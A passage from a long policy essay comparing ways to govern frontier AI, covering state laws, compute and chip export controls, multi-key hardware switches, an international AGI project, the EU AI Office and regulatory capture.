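A government could also leave the work to regulators it already has. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, made this case in 2023 in *The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”*, after a Senate hearing where witnesses including OpenAI's Sam Altman partly embraced ideas such as a licensing agency.

The R Street Institute argues that separate agencies already have the expertise to judge AI in their own fields. The technical knowledge behind AI has a common core, but judging a medical program takes different knowledge from judging a self-driving car. An agency with authority over every use of AI would regulate the whole economy and become what R Street calls a "shadow legislator". R Street also warns of capture. An agency that makes rules for a single industry shares that industry's interest in avoiding disruption,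 and the companies that help write the first rules can make them expensive for newcomers. R Street therefore favors examining each use of AI and strengthening an existing agency where there is a gap.

The argument about expertise is strong against an agency for all of AI, but weaker against one that deals only with catastrophic risks from frontier models, because those risks are not confined to one sector. A water regulator, for example, can order a treatment plant to protect its controllers, but it has no authority over Corvus.

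The events of 2026 also weaken the case for doing without an agency. The United States got de facto licensing without creating a licensing agency, and no statute limited that licensing. The largest developers gained the kind of advantage over smaller ones that R Street Institute had feared.

State governments also regulate AI, and they do not answer to the president. Connecticut's SB 5, which Governor Ned Lamont signed in May, covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, according to National Law Review's *SB 5* (2026). Its protections for whistleblowers who work on large frontier models took effect on October 1, according to Connecticut Public's *New CT AI, data privacy laws go into effect Oct. 1* (2026). The July text of the FRONTIER Act left out such protections. Kalkar and colleagues report that Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo independent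 audits every year from 2028.

These state laws guard better against capture than against overreach. A state can demand an audit when federal officials ignore a problem, but it cannot cancel an order from the Commerce Department. Congress can also displace state laws, as the FRONTIER Act would. Where state laws differ, a developer may have to satisfy several sets of auditors. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) warns that uneven rules create havens for companies that want to avoid regulation. If a state's law covers everyone who sells there, a developer cannot escape it by moving its offices, but it could stop selling in a small state.

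### Laws for a hostile administration

Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* argues that, because officials change, AI laws should be designed to keep working even when the executive branch is hostile or incompetent, just as aircraft are designed to land after losing an engine. President Biden's AI order depended on the executive branch, and the Trump administration rescinded it in its first week.

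The essay's first example is the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, the bill that Obernolte introduced in the House in 2025. Most existing protections cover reports of lawbreaking, but an engineer may see a model do something dangerous that no law forbids. The bill would also protect a worker who reasonably believes that a company has failed to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety. An employee who suffers retaliation could complain to the Labor Department, then go to federal court if the department has not issued a final decision after 180 days.

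A hostile department could therefore delay a case, but not indefinitely. It could still rush out a badly reasoned decision on day 179, as Asterisk concedes, but that decision would be a public position that others could challenge.

The second example is technical expertise outside the executive branch. Congress had an Office of Technology Assessment from 1972 until it defunded it in 1995, and now relies heavily on lobbyists and federal agencies for technical advice. Asterisk proposes reviving the office or building a modern equivalent. It also suggests a federally funded network of experts, based at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), to help state attorneys general and courts.

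The FTC is an odd choice because its chair sits on the Super Intelligence Force and a president can dismiss its commissioners at will. A hostile president could therefore disrupt the network when the states needed it most. The states could avoid this by employing the experts jointly, though they would have to find the money. A president has less power over an office inside Congress, but Congress can close it, as it did the first one.

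### The danger that nobody acts

Critics of divided power can answer that its advocates worry too much about a regulator that does wrong and too little about one that does nothing. When several bodies are in charge, each may assume that another is handling a problem. They may also repeat one another's work, which wastes the time of the few people who can test a frontier model. If five bodies share the available experts, all five could be too weak to challenge a developer. The most serious objection is that a model could keep helping attackers while the agencies negotiate.

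The table applies each version to Corvus, assuming that no separate federal agency has an emergency power.

| Version | If companies capture one body | If a president wants to abuse the power | Could anyone force Corvus off the market within a day? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several developers | Other developers can still find and expose the flaw | No single project has all the best models | No | Forethought |
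| Regulatory markets | The government can close a lax regulator, unless companies have captured the licensing agency too | The president could lean on the licensing agency, which does not approve individual models | Only if Halden's regulator has that power | Hadfield and Clark |
| Voluntary certification | The commission can revoke the body's licence | The president could threaten only a developer's protection from lawsuits | No; Halden could keep selling and risk lawsuits | Ball |
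| Sector regulators and states | Another agency or a state may act | States keep their own laws but cannot cancel a federal order | Probably not | R Street Institute; National Law Review |
| Laws for a hostile administration | An employee can report the flaw and go to court over any retaliation | Congress and the states have their own experts | No | Asterisk |

The fourth column shows how much these proposals still need a body that can act alone. Forethought comes close to acknowledging this when it suggests, as one way to govern several projects, that a central body should have to approve the training of much more capable models. Asterisk accepts that divided authority can slow down a good administration, but argues that this is the safer mistake while nobody knows how large the risks are. That trade-off is easier to accept for rules about hiring software than for rules about a model that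 can attack a water supply.

As a compromise between the two sides, the law could let one official withdraw a model immediately, but only for a few days, and require a second body outside that official's control to approve any longer withdrawal. The FRONTIER Act provides for the quick first order, but the Secretary of Commerce both issues it and decides whether to extend it. The second body would need its own testers, as would the supervisor of a FINRA-style board.

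## The case for limits built into controls on computing power

A law can require a second body to approve a withdrawal, but an official who operates the controls on computing power can break the law and leave others to sue. Some writers therefore want to limit the controls themselves. They argue that it matters less whether a president, a Secretary of Commerce or an industry board runs the controls if they cover little, disclose little and need several people to operate them. A limit built into a chip also remains when the chip changes owners.

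### Five guardrails

Sastry and colleagues recommended five guardrails in 2024, and governments have followed some of them much more closely than others.

The limits would exclude small-scale computing and chips not made for AI. Almost everything people do now involves a computer, so an agency that could monitor all computing could monitor everybody. The exclusion would do little to weaken the controls, because fewer than one in 400,000 of the chips made in 2022 were AI chips for data centres. US rules have mostly followed this approach. A Commerce Department rule of November 2026 on renting compute to Chinese companies applies only to computing power above that of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

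Privacy protection limits what the agency learns about the companies it monitors, whose records could expose trade secrets. Cloud providers would check the identity of customers who buy compute in bulk, but not of those customers' own users. Where the technology allowed, the agency would receive only a yes or no on whether a computation had followed the rules. US export rules now require identity checks, but the yes-or-no report does not exist. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the United States, the EU and Britain had all relied on developers' self-reported figures. The US reporting duty ended when Trump rescinded Biden's AI order.

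Controls on computing power are blunt, and officials will be tempted to use them on small problems. Sastry and colleagues would therefore reserve preventive controls for harms too large to compensate for afterwards, such as catastrophes and threats to national security. US chip controls meet this condition on paper, though the government has since begun charging for exceptions.

Thresholds need a review at least once a year, because an outdated threshold can burden harmless companies or miss dangerous ones. The EU's threshold for its strictest duties is still 10^25 operations, while the compute used to train leading models has doubled about every six months. Officials can change the figure, but the law has no formula for updating it.

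The last guardrail is a set of legal safeguards, preferably in a statute. They would limit which controls the agency may impose, whom it may impose them on, and what information it may demand. They would also add procedures such as public comment and whistleblower protection. US practice is weakest on these safeguards. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce change export rules without consulting the public first and restricts what courts can review. The November rule took effect on November 19, 2026, while the public has until January 19 to comment, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

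### Measuring a training run without seeing inside it

To apply a threshold, an agency must know how much compute a developer used, but not what data the developer trained the model on. When a developer rents its chips, the cloud provider's bills contain most of the information the agency needs. An H100 running at 30 percent of its top speed, the rate Sastry and colleagues assume, performs about 3 × 10^14 operations a second. A run of 10^26 operations therefore takes about 94 million chip-hours, or 50,000 chips for 11 weeks. Halden's provider could report the chip-hours Halden used without opening any of its files.

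When a developer owns its data centres, no outside provider can report how much computing power it uses, so the chips themselves would have to count their operations. H100 chips already do this, but engineers designed the counters for finding faults, and Ansari considers them poorly protected against an owner who wants to falsify the counts. Secure meters would take between 18 months and four years to develop, and another four years to become common enough to be useful.

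Cryptography offers another route, the zero-knowledge proof, which lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. Under the scheme in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), a developer publishes digital fingerprints of its model and data, then proves that every step of training followed the declared program. The checker learns whether the run stayed within its limits but sees none of the data. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) explains how to fold the proofs for each step into one certificate for the whole run. Producing the proofs takes a lot of computing power, and the easiest place to start is fine-tuning that changes only a small part of a model. The method also covers only the runs a developer declares, so Halden could prove that its declared run was small without disclosing a larger one in another building.

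### Five keys and one switch

Chips could also be built to enforce a restriction only after several separate parties had signed it with their own cryptographic keys. Heim and colleagues compare this to the locks on nuclear weapons that need more than one authorised person to open. *Governable AI* (2025) describes the general form, in which any M of N people must sign a new rule before a machine applies it.

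Suppose the Commerce Department, a cyber-defence agency, a judge, an office of Congress and a state regulator each hold a key, and three must sign before Halden's chips stop running Corvus. A president who wants to punish Halden must control three key-holders. Companies that want to block a justified restriction must also capture three, because the remaining two could not approve it on their own.

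If four of five key-holders must approve a restriction, the president needs four of them to force one through, but the companies need only two to block it. In general, with *n* keys and *k* required approvals, forcing a restriction takes *k* captured key-holders and blocking one takes *n* − *k* + 1. With five keys the two numbers always add up to six, so any extra protection against overreach reduces protection against capture by the same amount.

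Whether chips run or stop by default matters as much as how many key-holders must sign. *Resourced Authority* (2026) describes chips that run only while they hold a signed licence with an expiry date. Key-holders can then stop a chip by refusing to sign, so requiring more signatures makes a chip easier to stop rather than harder.

| Design | Captured key-holders needed to force a restriction | Captured key-holders needed to block one |
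|---|---|---|
| Three of five must approve a restriction | 3 | 3 |
| Four of five must approve a restriction | 4 | 2 |
| Four of five must sign a licence to keep chips running | 2 | 4 |
| Any one of five can sign a licence to keep chips running | 5 | 1 |

The design in the bottom row comes from Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. They want to make it hard for any government to switch off a rival's chips. They also suggest that nobody should be able to stop chips from running in small clusters, or from running certain work that an authority had once approved. This would protect Halden from a vindictive president. But if the authority had approved Corvus before the tester found the flaw, nobody could use the chips to stop Corvus.

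These numbers hold only if the key-holders are independent of one another. A hacker who got control of the switch could also disable computers that other people depend on. Sastry and colleagues call controls of this kind highly speculative and would consider them only for extreme risks.

### The diffusion rule

US export controls test the simpler guardrails without using any of this hardware. In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI diffusion rule, which required licences for advanced chips worldwide. It capped the computing power that could go to each company and country, and gave approved data centres an easier route to the chips, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026). It also controlled the weights of some advanced models, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes.

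Officials have less room for favours when caps are published than when they decide privately about each customer. But comments on the export rule were due on May 15, 2025, the day most of its obligations began, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls new license exceptions aim to protect AI*. Companies and foreign governments could object, but nobody outside the executive branch had to approve the rule.

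Nobody outside it had to agree to drop the rule either. According to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but formally rescinded it only in November 2026. The caps stayed in the published regulations, unenforced, for those 18 months.

### Licences for a share of the sales

The administration then began bargaining over individual chips. In April 2025 it stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier controls. It allowed the sales after Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of the revenue. In December 2025 Trump agreed to sales of the more powerful H200. According to Cameron (2026), in *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told lawmakers a year later that Trump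 had asked for 50 percent, Huang had suggested 15, and they had settled on 25.

The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the 2018 Act forbids fees for export licence applications. Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, says Nvidia's general counsel raised objections. Tom's Hardware's *Congressman accuses Nvidia, Trump of violating constitutional restrictions on GPU export fees* reports that the administration then routed the Taiwan-made chips through the United States for inspection and charged a 25 percent *import* tariff on them. The objections therefore changed the form of the payment without stopping it.

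Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), Nvidia may ship to China at most half as many H200s as it ships to US customers, and a US laboratory with no financial interest in the sale must test samples. These conditions restrict Nvidia's sales but do not limit what officials can ask for in return for a license.

Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, argued that controlled sales would strengthen American technology. If he is right, the government had a reason to allow the sales without a fee. The fee also does not reduce any military risk the chips pose. It gives the Treasury a financial interest in more sales, and a government stake in Nvidia, which Trump says he has considered, would increase that interest.

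Few people were in a position to object. There was no public comment period, and other departments' role in reviewing licences was not public. Nvidia had grounds to challenge the payment but wanted the market, which Huang called "a big gift." Congress could hold hearings, but the public saw the licence files only on November 19, 2026, when a House committee released them. The files showed that Commerce had approved nearly 580,000 H200s for Chinese firms, including some the committee described as designated military companies.

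The Chinese government was the most effective objector. Its planning agency approves each purchase separately and let ByteDance and Tencent import only about 10,000 chips each, according to Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Around 600,000 more were waiting in Hong Kong when Nvidia confirmed in November that it had stopped shipping licensed chips to China, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*. Nvidia did not explain why.

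### Three bills on chips

Congress may write some limits into law. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, one generation beyond the H200, for at least 18 months. It would also give Congress a larger role in reviewing changes to export rules, which Commerce can now make alone, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. The Chip Security Act would make Commerce require a way to track exported advanced chips. The Match Act would press allies to stop selling chipmaking machines to China.

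The bills gained support in November after Huang admitted an affair with a woman whom US officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence, which Beijing denies. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Huang resigned and that Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later, after Trump lobbied it directly. On December 3, Senator Tim Scott became the last lawmaker to agree to put all three bills in the annual defence package, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress had not yet passed the package.

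Trump could veto the defence bill, but Darrell West of the Brookings Institution said in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that Trump needs the military spending in it. Companies could also lobby against the bills. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, got a similar measure removed from that year's defence bill.

Nvidia's trade association had called compulsory chip tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia staff privately told him the company could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). On November 30 Nvidia announced that it would require some foreign cloud companies to use its tracking software. An agency without its own chip engineers might have accepted the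 association's view.

Of the three bills, only the Overwatch Act would do much to limit the agency, and it would mainly limit the agency's leniency towards China. None of them would have stopped the June order against Anthropic, which concerned models. Tracking gives Commerce more information about who owns chips, though the Chip Security Act as drafted would also allow inspections or company statements in place of signals from the chips.

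### Objections

As algorithms improve, an agency comes under pressure to keep lowering its thresholds, which conflicts with the guardrail that exempts small users. A lower threshold for one kind of model can help. The 2023 US order set its reporting threshold at 10^23 operations for models trained on biological sequences, a thousandth of the general figure. But thresholds on training don't catch cheap changes made afterwards. Sastry and colleagues cite researchers who removed the safety training from one of Meta's models for $200 on a single chip. They accept that compute controls may only delay the spread of dangerous abilities, giving defenders time to prepare.

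Companies also fear that verification will leak their secrets. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes secure hardware that could run a regulator's test on a developer's model and reveal only the result, so neither side sees the other's material. Engineers have built prototypes. Aarne and Petrie add that owners would always know what they were disclosing and could refuse an illegal request. But a company that depends on the agency for its next licence may not feel free to refuse.

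The hardest problem is that requiring five keys protects nobody if someone else can change the mechanism that checks them. In one arrangement that Sastry and colleagues sketch, the regulator renews each chip's licence, the chip's producer administers it, and new policies arrive as software updates. A government with power over Nvidia could order an update that bypassed the other key-holders. It could also have a secret weakness put into the design or added at the factory. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged back doors in its H20 chip.

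Aarne and Petrie propose putting outside inspectors in the factories to test about one device in every thousand. If someone altered 1,000 devices, the inspectors would have a 63 percent chance of testing at least one. If someone altered only one, which might be enough to steal a model, the chance would be one in a thousand. Ansari thinks a realistic aim is hardware that shows when someone has tampered with it, since no chip can resist a determined state forever.

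*The Open-Weight Paradox* treats adoption as a bigger obstacle than engineering, because the leading AI states have little reason to accept such devices in their own chips. Engineering seems to be a serious obstacle too, since on Ansari's timetable secure meters would not be widespread until the early 2030s even if chip companies started now.

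## The case for control shared among states

Limits built into chips bind a government only if it lets someone install them. Other writers would rather give foreign governments a share in the decisions. They argue that an agency that ran or approved the world's most capable AI should not answer to one government, because it could decide the future of countries whose citizens had never voted for it. António Guterres, the United Nations secretary-general, told a conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that such technology "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). A month earlier, one letter from the US Commerce Department had ended access to Fable 5 for users everywhere, and no other government had a vote on the decision.

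### A joint project to build AGI

The most detailed design is in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, which includes a draft treaty in plain English. The design borrows from Intelsat, the consortium that governments set up in 1964 to run communications satellites.

The project would have nine founding members. Five are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence. The other four are the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea, which are essential to the supply of advanced chips. Taiwan, which makes most of those chips, would not be a founder but could join later under the name Chinese Taipei. The founders would also invite China, the EU, all other countries and any company worth more than $1 trillion.

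The project would hire one or more companies to build AGI. Member countries would contribute money, goods or services, and would promise not to train any model with more than 10^27 operations without the project's approval. They would also accept oversight to confirm they were not giving such a model the ability to automate AI research. In return, they would get votes, a share of the profits and the right to buy the best chips.

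Countries that stayed out would still benefit if they were "in good standing", meaning they had neither trained a model above the limit without permission nor attacked a member. They would receive part of the profits and could buy access to models the project chose to offer. The project would also promise not to use AI to violate their sovereignty, and to give them a fair share of resources that AI made newly valuable. Countries not in good standing would lose all AI-related trade. Forethought wants these benefits to be large because a country that expects to lose everything has more reason to steal the model, cut corners on safety in a race of its own, or bomb a data centre.

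Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted model weights, perhaps using secret sharing, a method in which a set number of parts can rebuild the whole but any smaller number reveals nothing. This protects a stored copy well, but the parts have to be combined whenever the model runs, and much of the time it would run in the United States.

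### Who could block a release

Countries would vote in proportion to their equity. The United States would hold 52 percent and the other eight founders 15 percent between them. Another 10 percent would go to countries in good standing, half of it divided equally and half by population. Companies and other countries could buy the remaining 23 percent in stages, but companies' shares would carry no votes.

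Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds. These include choosing the company that builds AGI, constraining the values it gives the models, deploying a model, releasing its weights, judging whether a country is in good standing and amending the treaty.

Suppose the project has finished a model and the United States wants to deploy it, but Britain, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan think the safety tests were inadequate. If the eight smaller founders have equal shares, each holds just under 1.9 percent. The United States and its four supporters have 59.5 percent, so they need another 7.2 points from countries outside the founding group. The four objectors have 7.5 percent, so they need almost 26 of the 33 points that the founders do not hold to block the release.

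The result changes if the total excludes shares without votes. If companies bought the whole 23 percent, only 77 percent of shares would carry votes, and the American 52 percent would amount to 67.5 percent of the vote, enough to deploy the model over the objections of every other country. The United States could also do this on the first day, before anyone had bought any of those shares. Forethought's summary gives the United States 52 percent of the *votes*, so a finished treaty would need a rule to keep its voting share at that level.

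The summary also requires two-thirds of the founding members to agree to a major decision, a condition that the draft treaty omits. Six of the nine would have to agree, so the four objectors could stop the release by themselves. The founders would in effect be a second chamber. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* lists separate approval by groups of similar states among the main ways such bodies differ.

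| Rule for a decision | What the United States needs from others | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decision | Nothing | The United States |
| Major decision, all shares counted | 14.7 points of the other 48 | The United States, or others with more than 33.3 points |
| Major decision, 23 points without votes left out | Nothing | The United States |
| Major decision, with the founders' condition | 14.7 points and five of the other eight founders | The United States, any four founders, or others with more than 33.3 points |

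The founders' condition is therefore the main restraint on the United States, and it applies only to decisions on the list. The list does not clearly include how the project's own staff use an unreleased model. Unless the word "deploy" covers internal use, the United States could decide this alone.

A stronger, physical restraint would be to put kill switches in the data centres and give the leaders of all the founding members access to them. If each leader could act alone, New Zealand could stop the project even though it could never block it by voting, but so could anyone who bribed or threatened New Zealand's government. Forethought doubts that the United States would accept the switches. It suggests a milder version in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy its own. Doing so would slow the project but leave the American chips running.

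### Fixed votes for a limited time

Forethought wants several governments in charge mainly because it thinks the project could end up ruling the world. Its *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that, by default, the project's governing board will decide what the AI is built to value and whom it obeys. If AGI then speeds up AI research enough, it will soon produce systems far more capable than people. Whoever controls these systems could automate most of the economy, build an army and disarm every rival. The board could still hand power back, but nobody could force it to.

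If this might happen, ordinary democratic voting rules become risky. Under one person, one vote, a country could gain power by increasing its population, and AGI might let it do so quickly, by adding digital citizens or children born from artificial wombs and raised by robots. If each country had one vote instead, people in about 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times the voting power of an American. Forethought therefore prefers to weight votes roughly by size and then fix the weights, though it admits that fixed weights would become increasingly unfair as populations changed.

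For this reason among others, the whole arrangement should expire. The draft treaty calls for permanent arrangements within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. By then people would have had longer to think about them, and would have AGI to help. Intelsat is an encouraging precedent. Its members replaced their interim agreement with a permanent one in the early 1970s, and the United States, which had started with about 61 percent of the votes, accepted a limit of 40 percent. But satellites did not give the United States the power to ignore the other members, as AGI might. The draft treaty also has no rule for what happens if the negotiators fail, and a country that had gained enormously from the interim terms would have little reason to hurry.

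Forethought would also restrict control to democracies, partly because the United States would never agree to a global vote. Its other reason is that moving from one ruler to a coalition of 100 million people multiplies the number of people represented by 100 million, whereas moving from that coalition to the whole world multiplies it by less than 100. The arithmetic is correct, but it makes the exclusion of several billion people seem negligible.

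These conclusions are tentative. *AGI and World Government* covers only what would become more desirable if the world-government scenario were likely, and leaves other considerations aside. The treaty proposal's author has since become more hesitant about it, and now expects a less dramatic acceleration and thinks it more likely that ordinary commercial pressure will solve alignment. The project would also be a monopoly, with the same dangers that led Forethought to lean against a single Western project.

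### Owners in many countries

The philosopher Nick Bostrom would rely on shareholders more than on treaties. Under his model of "open global investment", one or more companies build AGI, and individuals, pension funds and governments around the world buy shares in them. A company might limit any one country to 20 percent of its shares. The host government still sets safety rules, but it promises not to nationalise the company, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell.

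The company's owners would help constrain the government. A president who tried to seize the company would be taking property from voters' pension funds, rich donors and foreign treasuries, and all of them would resist. Courts also have long experience protecting shareholders but none protecting members of an AGI project. Governments could adopt this model quickly because the present system is fairly close to it.

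Bostrom argues that a project owned by shareholders around the world would be fairer than a US government project. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. Americans are about 4.2 percent of the world's population. If they shared control of a project equally and nobody else had any, the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. He estimates that the coefficient for world share ownership is 0.90 to 0.92, which is only slightly more equal. People without savings would have a voice only if a government or charity bought shares for them.

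The model depends heavily on the host government, which could still forbid a release, halt development or stop sales abroad. After another order like the June letter, a shareholder in Jakarta would keep a claim on the company's profits but could not use its product. A later legislature could repeal the promise not to nationalise. Other governments could respond by closing their markets to the company or seizing its data centres on their territory. Bostrom would spread the data centres across countries partly for this reason.

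Wide ownership also protects mainly against overreach. It may make capture worse by giving governments a stake in a developer's sales, just as the fee on Nvidia's chips gave the US Treasury a stake in Nvidia's sales.

### The EU's AI Office

The European Union already shares power over AI among 27 states without having them vote on each case. Under the AI Act, only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can enforce the rules for general-purpose models, the large models on which other companies build products. The Commission gives this work to its AI Office, which is part of the Commission and has no separate legal identity.

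The Commission gained full enforcement powers over these models on August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, test a model, ask for access to its source code, and require a developer to fix a fault or to restrict or withdraw the model in the EU. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

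Four bodies limit what the Office can do:

- The Commission takes the formal decisions. One commissioner comes from each member state, and together they can overrule the Office's staff, perhaps because they are in the middle of a trade dispute with the developer's home country.
- The AI Board has one representative from each member state. The Office has to consult it before testing a model under these powers, but the Board only advises and cannot veto a decision.
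- A scientific panel of independent experts can send the Office a formal warning, called a qualified alert, when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU.
- The Court of Justice of the European Union can annul a decision, and can cancel, reduce or even increase a fine.

The panel is the most useful of these against capture. If the Office had taken a call from Halden and closed the file on Corvus, the experts could raise the matter with it again, and the Office would have to inform the Board before using its powers. But the Act says only that the Commission "may" then act. A member state can sue the Commission for failing to do something the law requires. Most of the American proposals lack this remedy, but the state would struggle to win when the law lets the Commission choose whether to act.

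Overreach is harder to judge, because the powers are only four months old. The Commission has to give a developer its preliminary findings and a chance to reply before imposing a fine. It can withdraw a model only from the EU market, so an order against Corvus would leave it on sale elsewhere, whether the order was justified or badly mistaken.

### The nuclear inspectors

Since the late 1950s, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has checked that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. A Board of 35 governments supervises it. The outgoing Board chooses 13 of them, chiefly those with the most advanced nuclear technology, and a conference of all the member states elects the other 22. Each Board member has one vote, and a simple majority decides most questions. The Board also appoints the director general, with the conference's approval.

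When inspectors find a breach, they report it to the director general, who passes the report to the Board. If the Board agrees that a state has broken its obligations, it calls on the state to correct the breach and informs the UN Security Council. The Board can cut off the agency's technical help, but only the Security Council can impose sanctions that every country must obey. Such sanctions need nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France.

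The procedure can work slowly or not at all. The Board found Iran in breach in September 2005 and reported it to the Security Council the following February. The Council first imposed sanctions on Iran in December 2006. In June 2011 the Board reported Syria for secretly building a reactor. Russia and China had voted against the report, and the Council took no action.

States deliberately limited the IAEA's powers, which makes them hard to abuse. Its inspectors can go only where a state's agreements allow, and they cannot shut down a reactor. As a result, the agency depends for enforcement on the Security Council, whose five permanent members are also the five countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states. These five accept inspections of their civilian sites voluntarily. A copy of this system for AI would have the same weakness, and it would matter more,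 because the United States and China are home to most frontier developers and each could veto action against its own companies.

### The organisation in Shanghai

China has sponsored a body that is much less powerful than Forethought's, though it has far more members than Forethought's nine founders. On July 16, 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that will promote cooperation and steer AI in "a beneficial, safe and fair direction".

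A Council makes WAICO's decisions and a Secretariat carries them out, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. The Council can admit observers and set up working groups. WAICO's priorities are to train people in developing countries, match those who need AI technology with those who can supply it, and support the UN's work on AI. None of this would let WAICO inspect a model or order a developer to withdraw one.

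The members include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, South Africa and Serbia, but not the United States or any EU country. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reported that China's legislature ratified the agreement on November 6. China was the first member to ratify it, and there were 38 founding countries by then, according to La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro*.

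Outside experts disagree about what WAICO is for. In CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), Michael Caster of the human rights group ARTICLE 19 sees it as a place to make state control of information look normal. Veronika Blablová, a researcher at CEIAS, thinks it mostly groups together projects China already runs with individual countries, and notes that little is known about its funding. She adds that abrupt American decisions, including the June order, may make China look like the steadier partner.

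Basu (2026), in *China's Pivot on Global AI*, expected China to use the organisation to coordinate its members' positions before UN debates. He also wrote in May that developing countries had not backed China's new institutions. Within two months developing countries had signed up, but signing commits them to little, and many of them also want to work with the United States and Europe.

For now, WAICO lets many countries take part, but it does not decide which models are safe to release or constrain China's own regulators.

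### Deadlock, drift and seizure

Every voting rule has drawbacks. According to *Lit review of some international organisations*, an informal survey, unanimity protects members from exploitation and makes them more likely to comply, but it is slow. Majority voting is quick but puts off states that expect to lose. Weighted voting attracts powerful states, but it lowers compliance and makes them more likely to exploit weaker ones. Forethought's design uses weighted voting despite these drawbacks, to get the United States to join. It avoids deadlock on ordinary decisions by letting one country make them, even though the plan is meant to stop one country from having control.

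The founders' condition brings back some deadlock, and as with licensed chips, the effect depends on what happens by default. A deadlock before release only keeps a model locked up. But if six founders must agree to withdraw a model already in use, any four with commercial interests could keep it running. For emergencies, the treaty could let any three founders suspend a model for a few days.

Deadlock among governments also gives an international secretariat more freedom. Its staff know more than the governments do, and the governments must agree before they can correct the staff, so the secretariat can slowly move away from what its founders wanted. Forethought lists bureaucracy and poor decisions among its main concerns about a joint project. An American majority would make the staff easier to correct, but it would also let a US president direct them.

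It is hard to decide how many votes authoritarian members should have. China would be free to join Forethought's proposed project as an ordinary member. Giving it many votes might help an authoritarian government shape the most powerful AI, but giving it few would leave it with a strong reason to build its own. Forethought would offer China benefits and reassurance but little formal power, and Beijing may well doubt promises from a project controlled by Washington.

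A founder could also turn authoritarian. Forethought argues that few democratic leaders want to be dictators, so the median leader in a coalition is much less likely to want that power than a single leader picked at random. This is a good argument for a coalition of equals, but it is weaker for a project where one government has 52 percent of the votes, because the median leader then decides very little.

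The last danger is that the host seizes everything. The United States would have half the data centres, probably the company doing the work, and far more soldiers than its partners. Forethought lists ways for the others to respond, such as refusing to sell chipmaking machines, selling them to China instead or closing their markets. The Netherlands has strong leverage because ASML, a Dutch company, makes these machines. But a ban on new machines would take months or years to have an effect, and the chips already installed in Texas would keep working. The partners would need kill switches to stop a seizure that takes an afternoon, and Forethought doubts the United States would accept them.

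## Do companies capture the agencies that oversee them?

Every arrangement described so far needs people who understand frontier models, and most of those people work for the companies that build them. Hassabis and Thomas would bring the overseer close to the industry to get these experts' help. Nguyen and colleagues would keep company money away from the safety standards, even though that makes the work harder to fund. Which approach is right depends largely on how often companies capture their regulators, and people allege capture far more often than they prove it.

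### Why five companies can outweigh millions of voters

The economist George Stigler made the classic argument in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), claiming that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which then works mainly for its benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, although people now closely associate him with the idea.

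Stigler's reasoning starts from how democracies make decisions. A government decision binds everybody, so everybody gets a say, including people with no interest in the subject. Holding a vote on each issue would be impractical, so voters choose representatives who decide thousands of issues for them. A voter who studies one rule therefore gains very little.

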